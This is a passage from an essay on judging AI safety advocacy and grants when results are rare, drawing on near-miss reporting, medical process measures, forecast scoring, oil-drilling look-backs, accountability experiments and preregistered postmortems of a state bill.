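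Collecting reports isn't enough if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 that were already in databases before the collision. It found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically, including 85 when they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

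Safety groups can make the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants. For example, a bill that passes by one vote because an opponent missed a flight is a near miss, but the staff who miscounted the votes will probably get the same praise as if they had won comfortably. A group can correct for this with little extra work by reviewing its narrow wins as carefully as its losses.

A confidential reporting system would be harder to copy. A large funder couldn't run it, because groups won't confess errors to the organization that decides their grants. Removing names also hides a report's author much better among thousands of flights a day than among a dozen political committees. Anyone who follows the field could identify the author of a report about misjudging a crowded House primary in Manhattan. If an organization that gives no grants ran a system covering many advocacy causes, there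 might be enough reports to hide individual groups.

### Medicine: checking the treatment instead of counting deaths

A hospital's death rate depends on how sick its patients are and how well it treats them. Statisticians adjust for age and severity, but they can't remove these differences completely. The systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* found 36 eligible studies, and even those that used the same method sometimes disagreed. For example, one found lower death rates at hospitals that followed good practice more closely, and another did not. Some results also take years. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, which describes how Japan chose between measures, explains that the usual measure of success in cancer care is five-year survival.

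The alternative is to measure the process of care. Researchers first use randomized trials to establish that a treatment saves lives. They then define which patients should get it, check those patients' medical records, and report what share received it.

Mant and Hicks (1995) found that measures of process in heart attack care could detect differences between hospitals with far fewer patients than death rates could. *Pharmacological management of acute myocardial infarction* describes an Australian program that gave hospitals guidelines and feedback on their performance. Use of clot-dissolving drugs rose from 31% to 70%. If these drugs cut the death rate from 12% to 9%, which is roughly what large trials found, that 39-point rise in use would lower the overall death rate by only 1.2 points.

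| What the researcher compares | Lower-quality care | Higher-quality care | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who received the drug | 31% | 70% | 22 |
| Share who died | 11.1% | 9.9% | About 10,800 |

The sample sizes use the same statistical standards as the earlier estimates for House races. A hospital that treated 500 heart attacks a year would need more than 21 years to collect 10,800 cases, but less than three weeks to collect 22. If half of the Australian study's 649 patients came before the change and half after, the drugs would have prevented about four deaths, while chance alone would typically move the difference in deaths by about eight. Someone judging the program by deaths could easily have concluded that it did nothing.

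Scoring doctors on the treatments they prescribe depends on evidence that those treatments work. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large randomized trial published in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. A hospital that had scored its doctors on how reliably they prescribed these drugs would have rewarded them for a practice that made patients more likely to die.

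Setting a target for a sound treatment can encourage doctors to misuse it. US hospitals once had to report how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. This gave doctors a reason to give antibiotics before they could tell whether a patient had pneumonia, and some hospitals reported more wrong diagnoses. Regulators relaxed the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

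Few advocacy practices are backed by evidence as good as a drug trial. Testing an advertisement on voters before buying airtime comes closest. A funder can count how many researchers it has trained, but nobody has shown how much an additional researcher lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The training may still be a good investment, but the number trained is an unproven substitute for the outcome that matters, as the number of patients with steady heartbeats was before 1989.

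### Intelligence analysis: scoring probabilities

Intelligence analysts study coups, wars and weapons programs, most of which are one-off events. They also traditionally expressed likelihood in vague words, which made their forecasts hard to prove wrong whatever happened. In 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

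The solution is to state a probability, define the event and deadline clearly enough for someone else to check, and score the forecast afterwards. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two analysts forecast a party's chances in ten elections, and the party wins five. The first gives it a 50% chance every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The second gives it an 80% chance in five races, where it wins four, and a 20% chance in the other five, where it wins one. The second analyst scores 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, since the party won as often as they forecast, but only the second distinguished likely wins from unlikely ones.

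Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. The analysts' main error was underconfidence, which nobody could have found by looking at one famous success or failure. Events they considered likely happened even more often than their probabilities implied, and making the probabilities more extreme substantially reduced the error.

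The study didn't test whether keeping score makes analysts better. A forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies provides better evidence. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament to different conditions and found that training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. The organizers could discover this only because they scored thousands of forecasts.

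Many accurate small forecasts don't protect against a large shared mistake. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Analysts had assumed the weapons existed when they interpreted ambiguous reports, so more reports and more analysts increased their confidence without adding much independent evidence.

This method works well for advocacy because a campaign produces many small events before its single result. Staff can forecast whether a senator will cosponsor a bill by March, how many votes it will get in committee, and what the next poll will show. If a group's 70% forecasts come true only half the time, it needs around 44 independent forecasts to have about an 80% chance of detecting the problem. One campaign could produce that many in a year, but the group will need more because forecasts about the same bill tend to succeed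 or fail together.

Forecasting scores don't measure whether a campaign changed anything, since someone could predict every vote correctly without knowing whether lobbying affected any of them. The US intelligence research agency IARPA worked on this problem in its FOCUS program, which tested counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds, where researchers can change one event and rerun history to see what happens. Analysts shouldn't rely on a method that does badly in these tests to judge whether SB 53 would have passed without SB 1047. Good results are useful evidence for a method, but the programmers of a simulated world decide what causes what, and nobody knows whether state legislatures follow similar rules.

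### Oil exploration: comparing estimates with results

An oil company can spend tens of millions of dollars on a dry well, but one large discovery can pay for many of them. Exploration is a better model for grantmakers than venture capital, although donors more often compare themselves to investors. Geologists write down the odds before drilling, and the result is usually clear within months. A startup can take ten years to succeed or fail, and its investors rarely publish what they had expected.

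Otis and Schneidermann (1997) described how Chevron assessed places to drill for oil. Geologists divided the chance of finding oil into separate requirements: a source rock that produced it, a porous reservoir to hold it, a trap to stop it from escaping, and the right timing and path for the oil to reach the trap. They estimated the probability of each requirement and multiplied the probabilities. They also estimated how much oil there would be and what it would be worth. After drilling, they compared the results with the original estimates.

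If the four requirements have illustrative chances of 90%, 70%, 60% and 80%, a well has about a 30% chance of success. A company that drilled 20 such wells would expect about six discoveries. Finding only two would be a bad sign, because a company with correct estimates would find two or fewer less than 4% of the time. Checking each requirement separately can show where the problem is. If only six wells had a working trap instead of the expected 12, the geologists are probably too optimistic about traps. A company that recorded only whether each well found oil would know that something was wrong but not which estimate to fix.

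Look-backs have been better at finding bias than at removing it. Norwegian regulators collect the production forecasts that oil companies make when they decide to develop a field. *Production Forecasting: Optimistic and Overconfident—Over and Over Again* (Bratvold et al., 2020) compared those forecasts with actual production from 56 fields between 1995 and 2017. The forecasts were too high on average, and their ranges were too narrow. As the title suggests, the industry kept repeating these errors.

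Organizations that choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, even when their estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly $100 million, and estimates of their value are typically off by $30 million in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $146 million, so a company that picks that project should expect it to be worth about $46 million less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse. March and colleagues made the related argument that organizations' decision processes produce overly optimistic expectations. The solution is to shrink the estimates toward the average before choosing, and to shrink less reliable estimates more.

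A funder that picks the most promising 5% of its applications has the same problem. The chosen grants can turn out worse than forecast even if its staff are careful and grantees don't exaggerate. The funder should also follow some of the applications it rejected, many of which will have found money elsewhere, to check whether it is turning down the right ones. Oil companies can sometimes do this when a competitor drills an area they passed over.

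Of the five devices, this one fits grantmaking best. Like the geologists, Coefficient Giving could break its existing forecasts of grant success into steps, such as whether the grantee will hire the people it needs, finish the research on time, and get it to officials who can use it. With 100 similar grants, it would learn within two or three years which steps it misjudges. A small advocacy group would have to pool its estimates with those of other groups to get enough results.

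The last step is the weak point because a funder can't measure how much safer a research paper made AI, as a driller can measure how much oil came out of the ground. The look-back can show that staff are good at predicting publications and meetings, but not that they are good at choosing grants that reduce risk.

### What the devices need

Each method substitutes a more common result for a rare one, which requires knowing how the two are connected. Nuclear engineers know which combinations of failures damage a core, and doctors have trials linking drugs to survival. There is no comparable evidence on how much a published safety plan lowers the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. Forecast scores are a partial exception because they need no causal theory, but without one they can't show that a campaign had any effect.

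The parts also have to keep behaving in roughly the same way. Political opponents, unlike relief valves, adapt to what people learn about them, so failure rates from one election may be wrong by the next. People also need to agree on how to judge the outcome. Drillers can tell whether a well found oil, but safety advocates still disagree about whether it is good news when the most safety-minded AI company takes the lead.

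Different parts of AI safety work meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Work | How often results arrive | Do people agree on the result? | Known link to the larger goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advertisements | Thousands of viewers per test | Yes | Some evidence of a small effect on votes |
| Counting votes before a bill reaches the floor | Dozens of legislators per bill | Yes, except for promises that leaders release | Clear link to passing the bill, uncertain link to safer AI |
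| Training researchers | About 100 people a year in a large program | On jobs, but less on the value of the work | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Lab engagement | One or two efforts over several years | Often not | Disputed |

A group can use these devices for the first two rows almost immediately. For lab engagement, it can still forecast small events, such as whether a company will publish a promised safety report by June. But even a perfect record on such forecasts would not show whether the engagement makes the company safer or only makes it look safer.

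## Rating the decision process, and the case for holding people to results

When results are rare or disputed, a funder can still rate how someone reached a decision, but a good rating can become an excuse for failure. Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether to hold people accountable for their methods or their results.

### Six questions about a decision

Ronald Howard, Carl Spetzler and other decision analysts developed a checklist of six elements that every good decision needs. A funder could apply it to the $2 million House campaign like this:

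| Element | Question about the campaign grant |
|---|---|
| Frame | Is the goal to win this seat, or to show other legislators that they can safely support AI bills? |
| Alternatives | What else could $2 million pay for, and why did the group reject it? |
| Information | Which polls did the group see, including the bad ones, and what odds did they imply with and without the money? |
| Values | Is this seat really worth more than $40 million to the group? |
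| Reasoning | Does the conclusion follow from the odds and values, and how wrong could the estimates be before the answer changed? |
| Commitment to act | Who will run the campaign, and who can stop it if the polls collapse? |

The analysts rate each element from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that further work wouldn't be worth the effort. They consider a decision only as good as its weakest element, so a reviewer shouldn't average the ratings. A plan with five ratings of 90% and one of 20% averages 78%, but if the 20% is for information, the group is spending $2 million based on odds that nobody checked.

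A reviewer can answer most of these questions from documents written before the result. The frame is the hardest element to rate, because those documents rarely mention a question that people failed to ask.

### Reviewing a decision without its result

In an outcome-blind review, people who don't know how a decision turned out rate it from its original documents. Someone outside the review collects the memo, polls and budget, removes everything written after the decision, and disguises the names. The reviewers then rate the six elements and estimate the chance of success. The files should include wins, losses and bets the group turned down, so that reviewers can't guess the result from which decisions were included.

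Some scientific journals use a version of this called a registered report. They decide whether to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone has collected the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but the gap is so large that ordinary journals were probably also selecting for positive results.

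It is hard to disguise a famous bet well enough that reviewers won't know how it turned out. Anyone who knows enough about New York politics to judge the spending on Alex Bores also knows that he lost. A group can avoid this problem by holding the review after the decision but before the result is known.

Blind reviewers can still disagree, so one colleague's opinion of a memo is weak evidence of its quality. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists rate 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement among reviewers of the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good ones, but funders often have to do that too. Averaging more reviewers makes ratings more consistent. If any two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.3, the average of three reviewers will correlate at about 0.56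 with the average of another three. With eight in each group, the correlation rises to 0.77.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasting record

A calibration record, which compares someone's stated probabilities with what happened, tests the information behind many decisions at once. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) presents such a record for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its staff could add forecasts to the write-up of each proposed grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a set date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 382 true and 361 false.

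The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 staff would have got by always saying 50%. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the US intelligence forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is 0.25 here, because about half of the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Prieto puts it at 0.037, about 15% of the maximum. That leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. When staff said 30%, the event happened roughly 30% of the time, but they were not much better than chance at telling which of the outcomes they hoped for would happen. Prieto notes that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes, and that better resolution would take much more work on each one.

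The forecasts were well calibrated except above 90%, where only slightly more than half came true. There were just eight of these, so the evidence of overconfidence is suggestive at best. Staff also had a reason to exaggerate, because the forecasts appeared in documents that argued for a grant.

The record is an imperfect test of grantmaking because forecasters usually scored their own forecasts, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. Some of Prieto's examples are also about the funder's own future opinions, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. That forecast can come true because the staff like the grantee, even if the grant did no good.

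These seem to be the latest accuracy figures the funder has published. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often forecast grant results. In March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which supported outside work on forecasting, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, did a similar review of 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. It considered its score reasonable but thought it had a lot of work to do before the exercise was really useful.

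### The informativeness principle

The economist Bengt Holmström made the classic argument for counting results in 1979. In his model, an employer can't observe how hard an employee works, but can observe signals such as sales. Holmström proved that a signal should affect pay whenever it provides information about effort that the other signals don't. This is the informativeness principle. If the employee can only work hard or slack off, the best contract sets pay, w, so that

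1/u′(w) = λ + μ × (1 − L)

u′(w) is how much the employee values one more dollar at that level of pay, and λ and μ are positive constants. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed signals if the employee slacked off divided by their probability if the employee worked hard. Pay falls as L rises, and a signal that never changes L should not affect pay.

A process rating is one piece of evidence, and results usually add to it. Suppose that careful groups win 40% of their contests and careless ones 20%, and that reviewers give a good rating to 80% of careful groups and 60% of careless ones. A donor who starts at 50% should be 73% confident that a group was careful after a good rating and a win. After a good rating and a loss, the donor should return to 50%, because the loss exactly cancels the rating. The result would be irrelevant only if the rating already included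 all the relevant information in the result. For the same reason, Baron and Hershey let a judge use results when information is hidden.

Holmström's argument applies even when the employer has no doubt about the employee's effort. In the model, the contract makes working hard the employee's best choice, so the employer knows the employee worked hard. The employer still pays less after a bad result, because otherwise the employee would have had no reason to work hard. A donor can therefore tell a group that it made a good bet and, without contradiction, give it less money after a loss. Whether this is wise depends on how much the threat improves the group's work and how many good long shots it discourages.

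The principle implies that results should count but doesn't specify how much. A single win or loss is usually such weak evidence that it should barely affect the next grant. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can also draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. A group paid for each win, for example, has an obvious reason to move into safe seats.

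### How process ratings go wrong

People rated on their process can end up following procedures only for the sake of the rating. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the worry that employees will follow whatever procedure their organization accepts and then say, after a failure, that they did all they could. An advocacy group could produce a theory of change, a risk table and forecasts for every proposal without changing any decision.

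Process ratings can also protect insiders. Patil and colleagues report that partisans tend to want people they distrust held strictly to results, and people they trust judged more forgivingly on process. A safety donor might call Public First's loss in Manhattan a good bet that failed, but treat Leading the Future's loss in South Carolina as proof of a bad strategy. The donor should ask for both groups' odds and reasoning before excusing either, although the industry group is unlikely to share its memos.

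Intelligence agencies, which answer to rival parties, face the same problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that blaming agencies for whichever kind of error they made last rewards "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". They propose measures of forecasting accuracy that are transparent enough to convince both sides that nobody has politicized the estimates. Critics can dismiss a colleague's praise as favoritism more easily than they can dismiss a good accuracy score.

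A group shouldn't keep a good process rating after a long run of failures. Suppose the group claims in well-argued memos that it wins 40% of its contests, and a donor is 80% confident in that figure and thinks the rate is otherwise 20%. Eight straight losses are ten times as likely at the lower rate, so the donor's confidence in the 40% figure should fall to 29%. The donor should also trust the memos less.

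The most serious problem is that reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will approve reasoning that depends on it. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if all five believe that voters will reward candidates for supporting AI safety, they may never question it, however carefully they check the rest of the plan. Results are one of the few sources of evidence that don't depend on what the reviewers already believe.

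But results can't settle every disagreement about how to decide. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which standards of rationality to adopt. Without further assumptions, they argue, any definition of winning either counts a very wide range of beliefs and decisions as rational or replaces people's real goals with something else. Election wins, for example, would be a substitute goal for the donor, who wants safer AI.

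### What the accountability experiments found

Most early experiments favored accountability for process. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people gave better-calibrated probabilities when they expected to explain how they had reached their judgments than when they expected someone to check their accuracy. The researchers compared accountability for results to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit, which adds pressure without explaining how.

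Later work found limits to this advantage. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which participants made judgments from several cues. Accountability for process produced better judgments in simple tasks, where each cue could be considered separately, but had no such advantage in complex ones, where the meaning of a cue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reported no effect on either measure.

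Patil and colleagues also doubt that the early results apply to real organizations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. Employees usually know which procedures their managers like and can simply follow them. Participants who answered for their process often expected an interview about their thinking, whereas those who answered for results often got only a bonus for accuracy. Expecting an interview may have made participants feel respected.

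Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test during the fourth year of the intelligence forecasting tournament. Their 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants in the main comparison all received the same training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

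Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from a kind of outcome-blind review, in which an average of about 11 trained raters read each written explanation without seeing the forecaster's name or probability.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often reading an explanation led a rater to change their own forecast |
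|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

(The Brier scores are half the published figures, which use a scale from 0 to 2.)

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best as a group, and their lead over those held accountable for process grew over time. The differences were smaller at the individual level, where forecasters held accountable for both did about as well as those held accountable only for accuracy. The one advantage of process accountability was more persuasive explanations. But when raters changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. If a donor is comparing two memos, accountability for process may have made one more convincing without making the judgment behind it more accurate.

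The experiment gives less support for judging AI safety groups by wins than it first appears to. The forecasters got clear results about three times a month, while a safety group may get one a year. The researchers also scored probabilities, so someone who gave an event a 40% chance lost little when it didn't happen. That is a good reason to keep calibration records, but not to punish a group whose 40% bet failed.

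Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't help on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and sometimes made performance worse. Because AI campaigns are both, a funder shouldn't assume that accountability for either process or results will improve its grantees' judgment just because it improved forecasts in a tournament.

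### The complaint about AI safety grantmakers

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that had just shut down for lack of money, published a long criticism of how AI safety funders choose grants. It included a census, based on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, of the AI grantmaking staff at five institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy. According to the census, a few of these staff had worked at nonprofits outside effective altruism, but none had made grants there.

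The critic argued that this inexperience led to informal decisions. In homelessness services, where the critic had worked before, funders publish a list of criteria with points for each, and independent judges score the applications. The rejections CAIP received contained no scores. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller AI safety funder, did rate applications from −5 to +5 and fund those that averaged at least 2.9, but it had no written standard for what earned a 3.

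The critic had a personal stake, because all five funders had turned CAIP down. That is a reason to check the facts, but the census results would have been the same if CAIP had been funded. The same essay mentions a Longview Philanthropy employee who spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large traditional foundation. Longview had some outside experience, then, though apparently not on its AI team.

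One fund manager doubted that any functional fund has formal criteria, which the homelessness example contradicts, but several other replies are reasonable. Another manager worried that groups would chase whatever the criteria measured, for instance by scheduling hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic responded by proposing to score the quality of meetings too, and to let grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why. Others blamed a shortage of grantmakers, saying that few qualified candidates want to do the work full-time and that part-timers take almost as long to vet.

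In its 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving claims that its staff have more AI safety grantmaking experience than anyone else, with hundreds of grants since 2015 and private information about how they turned out. A new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In the comments, a member of the grantmaking staff says that some successful hires came straight from university, and another commenter points out that all the hires named went to Harvard or Oxford.

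A third commenter, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the shortage hard to believe. That fund hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The staff member answered that good groups can lack money for other reasons, such as wanting a wider mix of donors, and that many of the new hires would design projects and recruit founders for them, which takes far more time than judging applications.

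Neither side can show that its grantmakers choose better. The critic admits that nobody gets much feedback on which AI policy grants worked, so there is no evidence that people from traditional foundations would do better. The same lack of feedback weakens Coefficient Giving's claim to have learned from ten years of watching its grants. The complaint about missing criteria is stronger because it doesn't depend on results. If a funder writes down its reasons under headings such as the six elements, outsiders can check them, and the cost is small compared with a $30 million portfolio.

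### Paying evaluators a share

Newer arrangements let donors choose whose judgment to follow. On the platform Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects and funders decide how much money to allocate according to each evaluator's ranking. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, projected that funders would give out $15–25 million in the first round and described plans for a new round every three months. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. Funders can read the applications and almost all evaluations before committing money.

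This brings in people from outside the big funders and exposes their reasoning to criticism. But an evaluator's fee depends on how much money they attract, not on what the grants achieve, so it rewards persuasive explanations, as the process score did in the tournament. Evaluators with poor judgment could lose funders in later rounds, but only if someone finds out how their grants turned out.

An evaluator's account of the first round, also called *Lightcone Commons* (2026), is unusually frank. The evaluator earned $100,000 for recommendations that led funders to move about $5 million. About $2 million of that went to people the evaluator was close to or had another conflict of interest with, including $700,000 for a group led by a former partner. The evaluator told the funders about these conflicts. The evaluator might have spent more time on the job if such a large sum had seemed likely,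 and explains one $100,000 recommendation by saying that it seemed sensible but the details are hard to remember.

These grants weren't necessarily bad, since someone who knows a project's leader well may have better information about the project than a stranger does. But funders can't easily distinguish that information from affection, and disclosure doesn't help them do so.

The platform also lets funders give chosen people a budget to spend immediately, and encourages funders to increase the budgets of people whose grants are later evaluated as highly impactful. This is closer to accountability for results, but rounds are only three months apart, so the result will often be another evaluator's opinion. A separate project, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, plans to let reviewers build public track records, starting with a $1 million round. These records will be more useful if reviewers state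 probabilities for events that others can check.

### When results should weigh more

Results deserve more weight when a funder makes many similar bets. A funder with 100 comparable grants can hold its staff accountable for how well their forecasts matched the results, which doesn't punish anyone for backing a long shot if they stated the odds honestly. A donor who has funded one House race can't do this and should rely mostly on the six questions.

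Results also deserve more weight when important information is hidden, for example when a donor has seen only a polished summary. A group that wants donors to be patient after a defeat can earn their patience by sharing the whole file before the vote.

The third case is an evaluator who is close to the grantee. Suppose a friend of a group's director would rate 95% of careful groups and 90% of careless ones as good. A good rating then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so it is weaker evidence than a single win (2 in the earlier example) or a single loss (0.75). Closeness still has some value, because an insider may know the politics well enough to judge an advocate's work, as Teles and Schmitt want evaluators to. A funder can keep that knowledge by having the insider explain the case and someone without ties to the group rate it.

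All three cases require a result that people can observe and agree on. Many AI safety grants don't produce one for years, if ever. If the only person vouching for such a grant is a friend of the grantee, waiting for results won't help, and the funder needs a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the friend's assumptions.

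## Postmortems specified before the result

In a preregistered postmortem, people review a result using questions, predictions and updating rules they wrote down before they knew the result. This removes some of the choices reviewers could use to reach the verdict they wanted. After Alex Bores lost, a donor's confidence in the spending could end up anywhere from 38% to 61%, depending on which forecast the donor chose. The verdict on the campaign for SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, depended on the date chosen for the review.

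### Three related practices

A premortem also takes place before the result, but its purpose is to improve the plan. In Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), team members assume that their project has just failed and come up with plausible reasons. They don't have to state probabilities or later compare their list with what happened.

An after-action review is a meeting about a recent event. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) describes how the US Army's Opposing Force, a 2,500-member brigade that plays the enemy in training exercises, holds dozens of them in a week. Before a mock battle, its units rehearse the plan on a scale model of the terrain and predict what will happen, so each action tests a hypothesis about what the plan will achieve. After each phase, they ask what they intended, what happened, what caused it, and what they will keep or improve.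 This is close to a preregistered postmortem, but without written probabilities or rival explanations.

Scientists who preregister a study usually have many participants, so they can estimate how strong an effect is from the data. With a bill, the group gets only a few observations and has to judge in advance how likely each would be if its strategy worked and if it didn't.

It isn't clear whether any advocacy group or funder has gone through the whole procedure. Open Philanthropy has done parts of it. It set questions and review dates for its OpenAI grant but made no predictions, and its staff later made predictions with probabilities about many other grants. A reviewer can't tell from a probability alone which explanation a success or failure supports.

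### What to write before the result

Suppose a group is considering spending $600,000 to build a coalition of unions and parents' organizations behind a state AI bill. Before spending the money, it should record the decision, the evidence it had, and the alternatives it rejected, such as hiring one well-connected lobbyist for $200,000 or waiting a year. Critics can then compare the campaign with the options the group had.

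The group next estimates the bill's chance of becoming law with and without the campaign. It thinks the chance is 22.4% if the coalition strategy works and 7.5% if it doesn't. It is 50% confident in the strategy, so the overall chance with the campaign is about 15%. If a failed strategy leaves the bill's chances unchanged, the chance without the campaign is 7.5%, and the campaign adds about 7.5 percentage points on average. The group should therefore go ahead only if it values the law at more than about $8 million.

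A group could write down 5% instead of 15% to make a defeat look unavoidable and a win look brilliant. Scoring its forecasts would barely discourage this. If the true chance is 15%, the expected Brier score is 0.1275 for an honest forecast and 0.1375 for the low one. A better safeguard is to require the group to use the same odds when it asks for money. If the bill has only a 5% chance with the campaign, the campaign can't add more than five points, so the law has to be worth at least $12 million to justify the campaign.

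The third entry is the expected margin. The group might predict that the bill will have three votes to spare if the strategy works and none if it doesn't. It would also note that such predictions are typically off by six votes. Leaders release members from their promises once a vote is decided, so the group should compare its prediction with a private count from the day before rather than the official tally.

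The most important entry is a list of rival hypotheses, with the chance of clearing each stage if each one is true. "The strategy works" is too vague. The group could write that coalition members will win over legislators its own lobbyists couldn't, and list as a rival that members will lend their names without changing any votes. The hypotheses also predict more than votes. For example, if the first is right, undecided legislators should mention hearing from union members in their districts.

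The group should then write down stopping conditions that someone else could check. For example, it might stop spending if the bill dies in committee, or if fewer than half of the undecided legislators have met a coalition member by April 1. It should also name the evidence that would make it try the strategy again.

Finally, it names a reviewer and at least two dates, such as two weeks after the governor's decision and a year later. The reviewer should be someone who didn't propose the campaign and isn't close to the people who did. That person can also provide an outcome-blind review by rating the plan before the result is known.

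### What premortems add

A premortem is a quick way to find rival hypotheses and stopping triggers. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on Klein's method, allows about an hour for it. Participants imagine a complete fiasco and separately write down possible reasons for it, then take turns sharing them so that nobody has to be the only critic.

The best-known evidence for premortems is often overstated. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers didn't assess whether the extra reasons were any good. Klein's article nevertheless describes the finding as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly.

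Collins also describes a later experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016) that did test quality. Teams of experienced program managers and engineers, 101 people in total, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that scored well on both measures than teams that brainstormed, and they anticipated more of the surprises that occurred in the real project.

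Most other studies measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In an experiment with 53 students, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (*Premortem*, 2020) found that a premortem lowered confidence in a cybersecurity plan more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no clear difference between premortems done alone and in groups. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, which these studies didn't establish.

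Premortems can also lead people to make excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Those who imagined failing were more likely than those who imagined succeeding to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, but no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An advocacy group could easily fill its list with versions of "the industry outspent us", so it should also ask each person for at least one reason for failure that the group could do something about.

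### Following a bill through its stages

The group's stage estimates are as follows. Each percentage is the chance of clearing a stage once the bill has reached it.

| Stage | If the strategy works | If it doesn't | Likelihood ratio for clearing | Likelihood ratio for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 80% | 50% | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 70% | 50% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Signature | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 0.86 |

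The bill clears the committee and the floor, and then the governor vetoes it. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for those three events gives

1.60 × 1.40 × 0.86 = 1.92

The odds that the strategy works rise from even to 1.92 to 1, so the group's confidence goes from 50% to 66%. It rose to 62% after the committee vote and 69% after the floor vote, and then the veto lowered it by about three points.

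A reviewer who knew only that the bill had failed would have reached the opposite conclusion. The chance of failing somewhere is 77.6% if the strategy works and 92.5% if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.84, which lowers confidence in the strategy from 50% to 46%.

| How the bill ends | Chance if the strategy works | Chance if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in committee | 20% | 50% | 29% |
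| Fails on the floor | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Passes and is vetoed | 33.6% | 17.5% | 66% |
| Becomes law | 22.4% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Fails at an unknown stage | 77.6% | 92.5% | 46% |

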